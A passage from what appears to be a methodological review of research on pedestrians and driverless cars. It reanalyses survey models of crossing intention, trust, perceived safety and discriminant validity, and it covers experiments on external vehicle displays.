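Wang and colleagues ran their tests at marked crosswalks, which may explain why the displays made no difference to response times. In *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023) put 38 people at a virtual crossroads that had a zebra crossing in only half the trials. The car always stopped at the junction line first. In the trials where it gave way, it then crept forward for four seconds and stopped again for the pedestrian. In the others, it accelerated from the line across the pedestrian's path.

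In half the trials where the car gave way, a band of cyan light around the windscreen began to pulse as the car crept forward. Nobody had told participants what the light meant. When the car gave way, they set off after an average of 6.1 seconds with a zebra crossing and 8.9 seconds without one. The light made them set off earlier only when there was no zebra crossing. They set off 0.6 seconds earlier on average across both settings, so the difference without a zebra crossing was probably about a second.

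The zebra crossing also made people more likely to start crossing when the car was not going to give way. In those trials, participants set off while the car was slowing for the junction 33% of the time with a zebra crossing and 11% without one. They seem to have thought the car was braking for them, not for the junction, and the zebra crossing made this mistake more likely.

In interviews with 31 of the participants, 18 said they had used the car's speed to decide whether to cross, and only six mentioned the light. When asked what the light meant, nine said the car was yielding or about to stop, and ten said it was a signal for them to go. Others thought it was a turn signal or a sign that the car had detected them, and ten said they had no idea. Madigan and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to learn what such a light means without an explanation.

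Yet people could tell whether the light had affected them. The 18 participants who said in a questionnaire that it had influenced their crossing did set off sooner when it was on, while the 19 who said it hadn't did not. Participants' answers about the car's direction of approach were less reliable. Only five interviewees mentioned direction unprompted, but when asked directly, 23 said it mattered. It made no significant difference to when participants set off in front of a yielding car.

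Road equipment could reduce the need to read each car. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* reports that 731 people watched short videos of three systems and imagined crossing with each:

- Three LED bands on the car showed familiar road signals, such as green arrows with pedestrian symbols when it was safe to cross.
- An avatar of a bus driver on the windscreen spoke, smiled and opened its arms to invite people to cross.
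- Poles every five metres along the road carried traffic lights and countdowns, and could stop a car if something went wrong.

People had the best overall crossing experience with the poles. Respondents described safer crossing behaviour with the avatar than with the LED bands. But besides communicating, the poles could stop the cars. This may explain much of their advantage, since it would reassure even someone who could not understand the cars at all. The videos also explained the systems aloud, so respondents did not have to work out the signals themselves, unlike the participants at the virtual crossroads.

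### Missing drivers and unfamiliar technology

People tend to mention the missing driver when they describe what would make driverless vehicles hard to understand. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025), participants in two groups of seven stressed the cues they get from drivers. They also wanted clear information about how driverless vehicles behave and how the vehicles would be introduced into traffic.

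Pedestrians may miss the driver's gestures less in practice than in theory, because they already manage most crossings without an explicit signal from the driver. Schwartz and Gronier cite research by Lee and colleagues in which only about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture when letting someone cross, and fewer than 1% of vehicles used a signal such as flashing headlights. They also cite Sucha's finding that 84% of pedestrians said they tried to make eye contact with drivers. Both findings can be right, since eye contact is harder to observe than a wave.

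The groups preferred a display that projects a green pedestrian crossing onto the road when the car is going to wait. This preference is sensible, given how much a painted zebra crossing affected people at the virtual crossroads, but the projection signals only what that one car will do. The survey of 731 people included a situation in which a second car overtook the one that had stopped. A green crossing in front of the stopped car could easily make a pedestrian less likely to look for the second car.

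Older people who are less used to digital technology may find new displays hardest to follow, though the evidence is indirect. Liu, Ouyang and Wu (2026, *Exploring the Influence of Digital Competence on Older Pedestrians' Engagement*) surveyed 750 people aged 60 or over in Wuhan. They estimated each person's digital competence with item response theory, which accounts for some questions being harder than others. Competence affected how willing people were to engage with driverless vehicles, whether or not the vehicles had external displays. People who expected the vehicles to be easy to deal with also found them more useful and had a more favourable attitude towards them.

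These findings are about acceptance, not how well people understood the vehicles, and the survey had no younger group, so it can't establish that older people find driverless cars harder to understand. When the vehicles had displays, pedestrians who were more careful to follow the rules were less accepting. Liu and colleagues suggest that such people are wary of unfamiliar systems. That could be good judgement, since someone who doesn't know what a light means is right not to act on it.

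### Believing that you understand

The surveys measure whether people believe they would understand a driverless car. Measuring this belief is enough to predict intentions but, as with perceived control, the belief helps pedestrians cross safely only if it is accurate.

Motamedi and colleagues' respondents had very little experience of level 5 vehicles, so their scores are mostly predictions. Two people could both rate their understanding five out of five even if one expects a pulsing cyan light to mean "I am stopping" and the other expects it to mean "I have seen you". Their scores would differ only after a car detected the second person and drove on.

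Pedestrians can respond safely to a car's light without understanding it. Of the 18 people at the virtual crossroads who said the light had influenced them, 12 read it correctly. The other six thought it meant something else or gave an unclear answer. Acting on it was safe for all 18 because it came on only when the car was giving way. If another manufacturer used the same light to show that the car was driving itself, the same response could put them in front of a moving vehicle.

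Researchers could measure actual understanding by showing people clips of approaching cars, pausing each one before the outcome is clear, and asking how likely the car is to stop. If a person understands the cars, about nine in ten should stop in the clips where that person says 90%. The person should also give higher figures for the cars that stop than for those that don't, since someone who gave every car the average figure would pass the first test without being able to tell which cars will stop. Motamedi and colleagues already showed their respondents a two-minute video, so a few such clips would lengthen a survey only a little. Researchers could then check whether people who say they understand driverless cars are any better at predicting what the cars will do.

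## The extended model tested as a whole

Someone who feels safe crossing in front of a driverless car usually also trusts it, expects to understand it and thinks it fits the street. If a survey measures only one of these beliefs, that belief's estimated influence will include some of the influence of the others. Motamedi and colleagues therefore measured all four together, along with attitude, perceived control, social information and intention, and estimated how they are linked. They released the paper as a preprint in 2025, and Penn State's staff page *Sanaz Motamedi* lists it as a 2026 article in the International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction.

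### The respondents and the questionnaire

The researchers recruited people through research contacts, social media, conference materials and professional discussion boards. After they cleaned the data, 212 respondents remained, mostly in the United States. They were aged 17 to 77, with an average age of 28.65, and included equal numbers of men and women. About 27 had a disability or chronic condition, too few to analyse separately.

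The respondents rated their knowledge of the technology behind level 5 vehicles at an average of only 2.16 out of five, even though people who answer a survey on a professional discussion board may well know more about technology than most pedestrians.

Respondents had to watch the whole two-minute video before continuing, and anyone who failed either of two attention checks twice had to leave the survey. The video gave respondents a shared idea of what a level 5 vehicle is, and much of what they knew about one probably came from it. Because they all saw the same video, the survey can't show how much it shaped their answers.

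Respondents then rated 33 statements, in random order, on five-point scales. Four statements measured each of the eight constructs, and one statement was repeated as a check. Most averages were close to the middle of the scale. The four intention statements averaged between 2.95 and 3.63, and the statement that crossing in front of the vehicles would involve minimal risk averaged 2.79.

### Partial least squares in plain words

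A structural equation model is a set of regressions estimated together, in which the outcome of one can be a predictor in another. Here perceived safety predicts attitude, which predicts intention. The researchers draw each of their 15 hypotheses as an arrow. Twelve arrows run from the four added constructs to attitude, perceived control and social information, and the other three from those three to intention.

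Motamedi and colleagues used a version called partial least squares (PLS-SEM), which works roughly as follows:

1. **Score each construct.** The program combines a person's answers to the four statements about, say, perceived control into one score. It starts with rough weights and gives more weight to statements that are more closely related to the neighbouring constructs in the diagram. It repeats this until the weights settle.
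2. **Run the regressions.** It treats the scores as ordinary variables and estimates a standardised coefficient for every arrow.
3. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Programs usually do this by drawing many new samples from the respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeating the analysis on each. If a coefficient varies a lot from sample to sample, it is imprecise.

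A statement's loading is its correlation with the overall score for its topic. For perceived control, two statements had loadings of .84 and the others .59 and .50, so the score mostly reflects the first two. One trust statement had a loading of only .25. The average squared loading reported for trust is .694, which is close to what the other three statements give (.68) and far from what all four give (.53), so the researchers seem to have dropped that statement. They write that only three statements in the questionnaire had loadings below the usual standard of .70, but their table shows six.

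PLS builds its scores to predict the outcomes well. The older form of structural equation modelling tries to reproduce all the correlations in the data and measures how far off it is. If a diagram lacks a necessary arrow, the older method is more likely to show a misfit, while a PLS model can still have a high R² and seem sound.

### The 15 paths

| From | To | Predicted sign | Coefficient | p | Result |
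|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Intention | + | .647 | <.001 | Supported |
| Perceived control | Intention | + | .242 | <.001 | Supported |
| Social information | Intention | + | .115 | .006 | Supported |
| Perceived safety | Attitude | + | .542 | <.001 | Supported |
| Trust | Attitude | + | .211 | .001 | Supported |
| Understanding | Attitude | + | .110 | .047 | Supported |
| Compatibility | Attitude | + | .097 | .083 | **Not significant** |
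| Perceived safety | Perceived control | + | .359 | .001 | Supported |
| Compatibility | Perceived control | + | .255 | .003 | Supported |
| Understanding | Perceived control | + | .203 | .022 | Supported |
| Trust | Perceived control | + | .052 | .622 | **Not significant** |
| Compatibility | Social information | − | .274 | .015 | **Significant in the opposite direction** |
| Trust | Social information | − | .214 | .058 | **Not significant** |
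| Understanding | Social information | − | .052 | .705 | **Not significant** |
| Perceived safety | Social information | − | −.034 | .873 | **Not significant** |

Nine of the 15 hypotheses were supported, some narrowly. Understanding and compatibility had similar coefficients for attitude (.110 and .097), but only one of the two hypotheses was supported. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be more than half if none of the links were real. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 15, leaves six significant paths: from attitude and control to intention, from safety to attitude and control, from trust to attitude, and from compatibility to control. Both understanding paths and the reversed compatibility result lose significance.

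The explained variance in intention follows from the published figures. Multiplying each predictor's coefficient by its correlation with intention, and adding the products, gives:

R² = .647 × .863 + .242 × .728 + .115 × .476 = .79

The same calculation gives about .82 for attitude, .64 for perceived control and .22 for social information. The added constructs therefore explain attitude and control well, which is the suitable test given their place in the model. They explain much less of how far people rely on other pedestrians.

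An R² of .79 is very high for a survey of intentions. Kaye and colleagues' model explained 46% of the variance, and the average in Armitage and Conner's review was 39%. The added constructs have no direct paths to intention, so they can't have raised its R² directly, and the higher figure doesn't mean that the extended model is nearly twice as good. The difference must come from the core constructs and how the researchers measured them, or from the sample. Some of the questions also overlap in meaning, which raises the correlations.

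Attitude accounts for most of the difference. Its correlation with intention was .863 in Motamedi and colleagues' survey, against .46 in Kaye's. In the Motamedi survey, attitude added about 21 percentage points to what the other two predictors explained, while perceived control added three and social information one. In Kaye's survey, control added 11 points and attitude about one. Motamedi and colleagues cite Kaye's findings as support for their own. Attitude and control did predict intention in both surveys, but their order of importance was reversed.

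This is odd under Ajzen's rule, since only Kaye and colleagues asked about attitudes to crossing itself. One explanation is that the newer survey's intention measure is as general as its attitude measure, so someone who likes the idea of driverless vehicles can easily agree with the statements in both. That agreement doesn't show whether the person would step out in front of a car 20 metres away.

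### Trust, safety and watching other people

The researchers expected people who felt better about the vehicles to give less attention to other pedestrians, but none of the four paths supports this. In their discussion, they still write that higher trust and perceived safety were associated with "a reduced reliance on social cues", and liken this to Zhao and colleagues' findings on external displays.

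Their own results don't show that. The coefficient for trust was positive (.214), the one for safety was practically zero (−.034), and neither was significant. The plain correlations with social information were both positive, at .420 for trust and .404 for safety, so respondents who trusted the vehicles more, or felt safer around them, tended to say that other pedestrians influenced them more.

The survey doesn't rule out the researchers' idea either, at least for safety. Dividing that coefficient by its t-value gives a standard error of about .21, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.45 to +.38. Perceived safety is so closely tied to the other three beliefs that a sample of 212 people is too small to isolate its link with social information.

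The one significant path to social information, from compatibility, had the opposite sign from the one predicted. Besides the possibility raised earlier, that people expect to go on crossing as they always have, there are other explanations, all of them conjecture:

- Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. They would score high on compatibility and on social information without there being any link between the two. All four added constructs correlated with social information at between .39 and .44, which is what such a habit would produce.
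- A person who thinks the vehicles fit in may assume that other pedestrians know how to deal with them. Copying those pedestrians then makes sense.
- The influence could run the other way. Someone who always follows the crowd across may see no reason why driverless cars should change that, and so rate them as compatible with their crossing habits.

The result may also not be specific to compatibility. Its coefficient was only .06 higher than the one for trust, and each has a standard error of about .11, so trust could easily have been the significant predictor in another sample. Compatibility's indirect effect on intention through social information is also small, at about .03 (.274 × .115).

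Motamedi and colleagues also draw an inference that matters more for safety, that pedestrians will probably stay alert regardless of how much they trust the vehicles. Respondents were generally uncomfortable with the idea of doing other things while crossing in front of a driverless vehicle, rating it 1.89 out of five on average. But this was one of the trust statements, with a loading of .671, so people with higher trust scores were more comfortable with distraction, though part of that correlation arises because the statement contributes to the score. The low average only shows that most respondents would be alert at their present level of trust. If trust rises as people get used to the cars, the loading is a reason to expect less alertness.

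### Which added construct matters most

The added constructs have no direct path to intention, so the effect of each is the sum of its indirect effects, found by multiplying the coefficients along each path. If two respondents have the same trust, compatibility and understanding, but one scores a standard deviation higher on perceived safety, that person should score .542 of a standard deviation higher on attitude, which adds .542 × .647 = .35 of a standard deviation to intention. The path through perceived control adds .359 × .242 = .09, and the path through social information adds practically nothing.

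| Added construct | Through attitude | Through control | Through social information | Total effect on intention | Significant paths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | .35 | .09 | .00 | .43 | .44 |
| Trust | .14 | .01 | .02 | .17 | .14 |
| Compatibility | .06 | .06 | .03 | .16 | .09 |
| Understanding | .07 | .05 | .01 | .13 | .12 |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The last column sets every non-significant path to zero. This is a harsh rule, because the best estimate of such a path is still its coefficient, but it shows how much the ranking depends on uncertain paths.

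Perceived safety ranks first by a wide margin whether all paths are counted or only the significant ones, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion. Understanding ranks last when all paths are counted, and still ranks below trust when only the significant ones are. Yet in the abstract of the preprint's first version, which they later revised, Motamedi and colleagues wrote, "External factors, particularly perceived safety and understanding, strongly influence these constructs."

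They may have singled out understanding because it has significant paths to both attitude and perceived control, as safety does, whereas trust and compatibility each have only one of the two. But the number of paths doesn't measure their size. The researchers use a rule of thumb in which a coefficient of .10 is medium and .25 is large. By that standard, both understanding paths are medium, and among the added constructs only safety and compatibility have large effects. Their conclusion fits the coefficients better, since it describes the links with understanding as "comparatively weaker".

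Understanding could still matter more than the table suggests if some people trust the vehicle and feel safe because they understand it. The model can't show this, since its diagram has no arrows between the four added constructs. Trust had a similar indirect effect in the truck experiment by Ye and colleagues, where it affected perceived risk, which in turn affected the gaps people chose. If understanding works this way, a regression that includes all four constructs would attribute some of its influence to trust and perceived safety. That share could be large, because understanding correlated with trust at .789 and with perceived safety at .807.

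An external display that made a car easier to understand might change intentions mainly by making people feel safer. The coefficient for understanding would not include that effect, because it holds perceived safety fixed.

### The arrows that nobody drew

The totals above depend on the assumption that the added constructs affect intention only through attitude, perceived control and social information. Motamedi and colleagues did not test this assumption by adding direct paths, but readers can check it using the published correlations.

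If trust affected intention only through the three core constructs, the correlation between trust and intention should be about .242 × .699 + .647 × .827 + .115 × .420 = .75. The actual correlation was .831. For compatibility, the expected correlation is .72 and the actual one was .787. The gap is smaller for understanding (.73 against .772) and very small for perceived safety (.81 against .828). The core constructs therefore account for nearly all of the link between perceived safety and intention, but they leave part of the link between trust and intention unexplained.

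A regression based on the same correlations shows what would happen if all four had direct arrows to intention:

| Added construct | Direct effect | Total effect with direct arrows | Total effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | −.05 | .22 | .43 |
| Trust | .26 | .37 | .17 |
| Compatibility | .17 | .26 | .16 |
| Understanding | .03 | .11 | .13 |

Trust moves from a distant second to first, and the effect of perceived safety falls by half. The direct effects of trust and compatibility would be statistically significant, but those of safety and understanding would not. The coefficient for attitude as a predictor of intention would drop from .65 to .42, and the one for perceived control from .24 to .12.

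Adding the four direct paths raises the R² for intention only from .79 to .82, so one could not tell from explained variance that anything was missing. The four added constructs explain 78% of the variance by themselves, without attitude, control or social information, so either set of predictors could be mistaken for a nearly complete account of what people intend.

With direct arrows, trust's lead over safety is .15, with a standard error of about .12, so the order of the two is uncertain. PLS would also weight the individual statements slightly differently if the diagram changed. Still, the calculation shows that safety's first place depends on leaving out arrows that the data seem to call for.

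Noise in the control questions could also explain some of the direct effect, as in the earlier example where trust seemed to act directly but didn't. The control scale is the least reliable of the eight, with a Cronbach's alpha of .714. If trust is the only construct with a direct arrow, its coefficient is about .28, and correcting the control score for unreliability cuts this to about .17. Correcting the attitude score as well would lower it further, while correcting the trust score would raise it.

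A real direct effect of trust on intention is also plausible, because the attitude questions ask whether driverless vehicles are a good idea, and a person can think so and still not trust one to stop. The researchers define trust partly as how comfortable a person would feel if they or a loved one crossed in front of the vehicle, which is close to an attitude towards crossing. Trust may therefore be a proxy for the attitude that Ajzen's theory requires and this survey didn't measure. If so, better attitude questions would eliminate the direct effect. *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* did test trust as a direct predictor and found that it mattered alongside the theory's own constructs.

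The choice between the two diagrams affects the advice for manufacturers. Motamedi and colleagues advise them to put safety first and to make it obvious to pedestrians that the vehicle has detected them. That advice fits the model without direct arrows, in which perceived safety matters more than twice as much as any other factor. In the model with direct arrows, evidence that the vehicles are reliable might matter as much or more.

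The direction of the arrows in both diagrams is also an assumption. To support the path from perceived safety to attitude, the researchers cite earlier studies in which, by their own description, "more positive attitudes led to better perceptions of safety", which is the reverse of their hypothesis. The correlation of .887 between the two would be the same whichever came first, and PLS can't establish the order from a survey that asks about both on one occasion. If people first decide that driverless cars are good and then judge the crossing to be safe, making a car look safer would change intentions less than the .43 implies.

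## Whether the questionnaires measure separate things

A correlation of .887 between perceived safety and attitude may also mean that respondents in Motamedi and colleagues' survey hardly distinguished between the two. If two scales measure the same belief, the effect of one on the other means little. Researchers have standard tests for this, which check first whether the statements within a scale belong together and then whether the scales differ from one another.

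### From single statements to a scale

Squaring a statement's loading gives the share of the variance in answers to that statement that the construct accounts for, so at the usual minimum loading of .70, the construct accounts for about half of the variance.

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of statements in a scale (k) and with their average correlation (r̄). Its standardised version is:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

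Researchers usually want an alpha of at least .70. Motamedi and colleagues' attitude scale has an alpha of .931, which implies an average correlation of about .77 among its four statements. Their control scale barely passes at .714, which implies an average correlation of about .38.

The two control questions in the Australian survey correlated at only .291, which gives an alpha of .45, far short of .70. Kaye and colleagues would have needed six questions of that quality to reach that level. Their two intention questions, which asked whether people intended to cross and whether they planned to, were too similar, correlating at .928, so the second question added almost nothing.

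Kaye and colleagues also dropped a third norm question because the three together had an alpha of only .44. In their paper, the question is about "people who are not important to me", but in Deb and colleagues' original it was about people who are important. If the extra "not" was in the questionnaire and isn't just a misprint, the question asked what unimportant people would not think, which would explain why the answers didn't fit with those to the other two.

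Average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of a scale's squared loadings. For perceived control in the 2025 survey:

AVE = (.588² + .841² + .843² + .498²) / 4 = .503

The control score therefore accounts for barely half of the variance in the answers it is built from.

### The Fornell–Larcker test

A scale should have more in common with its own statements than with any other scale. The Fornell–Larcker test checks this by requiring the square root of a construct's AVE to be larger than its correlation with every other construct. Motamedi and colleagues publish all the numbers needed:

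| Construct | √AVE | Correlations above it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | .910 | None (highest: safety, .887) | Pass |
| Perceived safety | .885 | Attitude .887 | **Fail** |
| Intention | .880 | None (highest: attitude, .863) | Pass |
| Trust | .833 | Safety .845 | **Fail** |
| Compatibility | .787 | Safety .799 | **Fail** |
| Understanding | .785 | Safety .807, trust .789, attitude .787 | **Fail** |
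| Social information | .752 | None (highest: intention, .476) | Pass |
| Perceived control | .709 | Safety .768, intention .728, compatibility .728, understanding .721 | **Fail** |

Five of the eight constructs fail, including all four that the researchers added to Ajzen's theory. Yet they write that the model "demonstrated adequate discriminant validity", meaning that its scales measure separate things. The correlation table's layout may have hidden the problem. Researchers often put the square roots of the AVEs on the diagonal, which makes larger correlations easy to spot, but this table has 1.00 in every diagonal cell.

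Safety fails the test by .002, which is too small a margin to conclude much from. Perceived control fails by .059, and its score is more closely related to perceived safety than to a typical statement in its own questionnaire.

Control fails mostly because two of its statements have low loadings. Without them, the square root of the AVE would be about .84 and control would probably pass. Respondents also agreed more with those two statements (averages of 3.64 and 3.56) than with the others (3.04 and 2.80). The researchers' definition of control covers both how easy the crossing would be and whether the decision is up to the pedestrian, so the scale may have split between these two ideas, as the two Australian questions did. Dropping the two weak statements would improve the statistics, but it might also remove half of the concept.

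The test is lenient when researchers use partial least squares, because each statement is compared with a score that includes it, which inflates the loadings. In simulations where two supposed constructs are really one, the test usually doesn't detect this, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

A stricter alternative is the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT). It divides the average correlation between statements from different scales by the typical correlation between statements from the same scale:

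HTMT = r̄₁₂ / √(r̄₁ r̄₂)

A ratio near 1 means that statements from two different scales correlate about as strongly with each other as statements from the same scale do. The usual upper limit is .85, or .90 for constructs that are similar in meaning.

Motamedi and colleagues don't report correlations between single statements, but dividing the correlation between two scales by the square root of the product of their alphas gives roughly the same ratio. Of the 21 pairs of constructs that don't include social information, 19 have ratios above .90. Trust has a ratio of about 1.00 with both perceived safety and understanding. The lowest ratio is .85, between attitude and perceived control, which is some evidence that those two differ. Social information is clearly separate from the other constructs, with no ratio above .58.

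These estimates are probably too high, because alpha understates the reliability of a scale whose statements vary in quality. With composite reliability, a higher estimate that the researchers also report, six pairs remain above .90, and four of them involve trust. The original HTMT has a related weakness. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) point out that it assumes all the statements in a scale are equally good, which is seldom true. Their revised ratio drops this assumption and would suit the control scale better, but calculating it requires the correlations between statements.

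Measures in the Australian survey also overlap. The same correction puts the ratio for perceived control and intention at about .89, but this figure is rough because answers to the two control questions agree so poorly.

Methodologists also disagree about whether partial least squares suits this kind of scale. Critics say that the tests above assume a hidden trait that causes the answers, whereas the method only adds the answers into a score. Guenther, Guenther and colleagues reject that criticism. Correlations above .80 between supposedly different beliefs are a problem whoever is right.

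### What overlap does to a coefficient

Hardly anyone in the 2025 sample had high perceived safety and low trust. Based on the published correlations, trust, compatibility and understanding together predict 80% of the variance in perceived safety, which leaves 20% for estimating its separate effect. The standard error of that estimate is more than twice as large as it would be if the four beliefs were unrelated. With unrelated beliefs, about 42 respondents would give the same precision as the 212 in the sample.

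Predictions can still be fairly accurate when the coefficients are wrong. Suppose the true coefficients are .40 for safety and .10 for trust, but the estimates from a survey are reversed. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, the predicted intention is .50 standard deviations above average either way. The error changes the prediction only for people whose two scores differ, and scores that correlate at .845 seldom differ by much. For a typical respondent, the prediction would be off by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

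The same mistake would be serious for a manufacturer who wants to change only one of the two beliefs, because almost no respondents in the survey held one without the other.

The constructs in the 2025 survey, apart from social information, are so closely related that a single dimension would account for about 81% of the variance in all seven scores. Attitude alone explains 74% of the variance in intention, and the three predictors together explain 79%. The survey is good evidence that people who are favourable towards driverless vehicles say they would cross in front of them, but much weaker evidence about which of their beliefs is responsible.

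### Two kinds of attitude

The coefficient for attitude as a predictor of intention was .133 in the Australian survey and .647 in the 2025 one. Pedestrians in the two countries may differ, but the researchers also asked about different things:

| | Kaye and colleagues | Motamedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Crossing "in the presence of" the vehicles: unpleasant/pleasant, unfavourable/favourable, unsafe/safe, negative/positive | The vehicles in general: a good idea, better for the transport system, safer for all road users |
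| Safety | One of the four attitude ratings | A separate scale: risk in crossing, feeling safe around the vehicles, comparison with human drivers |
| Intention | Intending and planning to cross "in front of" the vehicles | Willingness, ability and feeling towards crossing in front of them |
| Answers | Word pairs for attitude, agreement for the rest | Agreement throughout |

The 2025 survey's definition of intention includes much of what is supposed to predict it. It mentions "ability", which is close to perceived control, and "feeling towards crossing", which is close to attitude in Ajzen's sense. The scales for attitude and safety also overlap. One safety statement is about whether the vehicles would pose minimal risk to road users, and part of the attitude scale is about whether they would make roads safer for all road users. A person could hardly agree with one and disagree with the other,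 so some of the .542 path from safety to attitude probably comes from this overlap.

Differences in reliability can also produce a large coefficient for attitude. If attitude, control and intention all measured just a general liking for driverless vehicles, with the alphas that Motamedi and colleagues report, a regression of intention on the other two would give attitude a coefficient of .78 and control one of .17. Attitude's would be larger only because its scale measures the liking more accurately. The actual coefficients were .647 and .242. The survey's correlations don't fit this extreme case exactly, but it shows that attitude could have a much larger coefficient than control even if the two had no separate roles.

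In the Australian survey, the wording of the questions makes attitude a weaker predictor of intention. For attitude, respondents used word pairs to rate crossing "in the presence of" the vehicles, which could mean crossing at traffic lights while a driverless vehicle waits in the queue. The questions about intention and confidence say "in front of", so confidence matches intention more closely than attitude does. The unsafe/safe rating also overlaps with confidence, since a person who expects to cross successfully presumably thinks it safe, and this leaves attitude less to add to the prediction.

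The different answer format probably matters less. Attitude was measured with word pairs and correlated with intention at .460. Perceived usefulness was measured on the same agreement scale as intention, and its correlation with intention was only slightly higher (.510).

None of this shows how much of the gap is due to wording. Researchers could find out cheaply by asking the same people both sets of attitude questions. Until someone does, neither coefficient is a good estimate of how much pedestrians' attitudes matter.

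### What people mean by intending to cross

Pedestrians can get the same score on "I intend to cross roads in front of fully AVs" while intending different things. Some may picture a car that has stopped to let them cross, much as people cross in front of human drivers every day. Others may picture a moving car and agree because they are sure it will brake, which is a risk.

German respondents to a questionnaire by Nordhoff and colleagues answered very differently depending on which of these the question resembled. On a seven-point scale, their average answer was 5.51 for expecting an automated vehicle to stop when they wanted to cross, 4.74 for planning to share the road with such vehicles, and 1.90 for intentionally stepping onto the road in front of one, the lowest average in the questionnaire. The Australians' average intention of 4.26 lies between these figures and may well combine answers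 from people who imagined different crossings.

The ambiguity affects how a finding can be used. A display that raises intention scores makes traffic flow better if intention means accepting a car that yields, but it may get somebody killed if intention means stepping out and relying on the brakes. The predictors could also differ, since crossing in front of a stopped car depends on believing that it will stay stopped, and stepping out in front of a moving one depends on believing that it has detected you.

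Other studies use "intention" even more loosely. Nordhoff and colleagues use it to mean planning or intending to share the road with automated vehicles. Pedestrians don't really get to decide this, because they will share the road with the vehicles as soon as a company starts running them in the neighbourhood. Li and colleagues call their outcome the intention to share roads, although their pedestrians answered questions about crossing in front of the vehicles.

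Questionnaires could clear up most of this by asking separately whether the person would cross in front of a driverless car that had stopped for them and whether they would step out before it had begun to slow down. Zhao and colleagues' Australian survey of risky crossings partly did this by describing the situation.

### The Delft questionnaire

Nordhoff and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center, developed the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P) to measure how far pedestrians accept automated vehicles. They arranged pedestrians' needs in a pyramid modeled on Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Safety and trust are at the bottom, followed by performance expectancy (whether the vehicles would help people get where they are going), comfort and pleasure, social influence, and well-being.

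In 2023, 136 people in Germany, with an average age of 31.5, took part in an online test. They answered the questions, watched short videos of an automated vehicle approaching in a space that cars and pedestrians share, and answered the questions again.

The answers did not support the pyramid of needs. The researchers grouped 44 statements by how the answers correlated, and 17 fell into one group, which they named performance expectancy. It included all three safety statements, all four about comfort and pleasure, and the statements about trusting the vehicle, finding it reliable and being comfortable if loved ones crossed in front of it. After the researchers removed more statements, the group had ten, including three about safety and none about trust. They could not test their predictions about comfort, pleasure and well-being because those needs no longer had scales.

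A second group, which they labelled trust, contained stepping out on purpose, paying the vehicles no attention and refusing to give way. Recklessness would be a better name for it. It also dropped out, which left five scales:

- performance expectancy, with ten statements
- social influence, with three
- affinity for technology (enjoying new technical systems), with seven
- detection, which is expecting the vehicle to notice the pedestrian and stop, with two
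- intention to share the road, with two

These five scales pass the Fornell–Larcker test easily. Before the videos, the smallest square root of an AVE was .81 and the highest correlation between two scales was .46. One would expect this after merging the statements that respondents didn't distinguish and discarding those that didn't fit. The questionnaire is therefore better suited than the 2025 survey to estimating separate effects, but it can't distinguish trust from safety.

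The measurement model misses two of the three standards of fit that the researchers set. Its comparative fit index is .89, where they wanted .95, and its approximation error is .10, where they wanted at most .08. One detection statement has a standardised loading of 1.01. A loading of this kind is a correlation and can't exceed 1, so the estimates for that scale are unreliable. There were only about three respondents per statement (136 people and 44 statements), so the statements could well group differently in a new sample, as has already happened with Deb and colleagues' questionnaire.

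Even so, the Delft result is consistent with the overlap in the 2025 survey. Teams in two countries wrote separate statements about safety, trust and comfort, and respondents answered them as if they were much the same. People who have hardly ever encountered a driverless car may not have separate beliefs about it yet.

### One questionnaire, one sitting

In these surveys, each person answers questions about both the predictors and the outcome within a few minutes, mostly on the same kind of scale. A habit of agreeing, or a good mood about technology that day, can therefore raise all the correlations. Researchers call this common method bias.

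The usual defences help a little. Motamedi and colleagues randomised the order of the questions so that respondents didn't answer a whole scale in one run, and Kaye and colleagues worded some questions in the opposite direction. Many researchers also check whether a single factor accounts for most of the variance in the answers, but a survey can pass that check and still have substantial bias.

Social information gives a rough idea of how much a habit of agreeing could explain. Its lowest correlation with another construct in the 2025 survey is .36. If the habit produced all of that correlation and raised every other one by as much, removing it would cut the correlation between attitude and intention from .86 to .79, so the habit can't be the main reason for the close link. This doesn't rule out a general enthusiasm for driverless cars, which would affect answers about the cars but not those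 about other pedestrians.

Researchers could keep a passing mood from affecting both sets of answers by asking about trust and safety one week and about intentions the next, though some respondents would not come back. The order of the answers would not show which belief came first.

The Delft study asked the same people the same questions twice. Between the first and second rounds, the correlation between performance expectancy and intention rose from .43 to .60, and the explained variance in intention rose from 52% to 67%. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that experience of the vehicles strengthened the effects. But people may answer more consistently the second time, and without a group that skipped the videos, there is no way to tell whether that explains the increases.

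An experiment is the better remedy because it can show both whether two beliefs are separate and how each affects the intention to cross. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents how reliably a car detects pedestrians at night. If this raises trust but not the general attitude to driverless vehicles, the two are separate, and the information caused any difference in intention between the halves. If every message that changes one belief changes the others equally, researchers might as well measure a single belief.

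The samples are another limitation. Motamedi and colleagues used a convenience sample, and Nordhoff and colleagues recruited partly through a university's participant pool. Almost a quarter of the Delft respondents had already experienced an automated vehicle, for example on a test ride. Researchers often defend such samples by saying they study how beliefs are related, not how many people hold them. That is reasonable if the relationships are the same for everyone, but in the Delft data the link between affinity for technology and intention was weaker among older people. The respondents in the 2025 survey were young on average, and its coefficients may not hold for a 70-year-old, who walks more slowly and risks worse injury from a misjudged crossing.

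## From stated intention to actual crossing

A questionnaire records only what people say, even if it separates trust from safety perfectly. In an interview with Tornikoski and Maalaoui (2019), Ajzen said his work was about "the relation between what people say and what they actually do". He recalled that social psychologists in the 1960s were surprised to find little evidence that attitudes predicted behaviour. Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do, but they still leave most of it unexplained.

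### How well intentions predict behaviour

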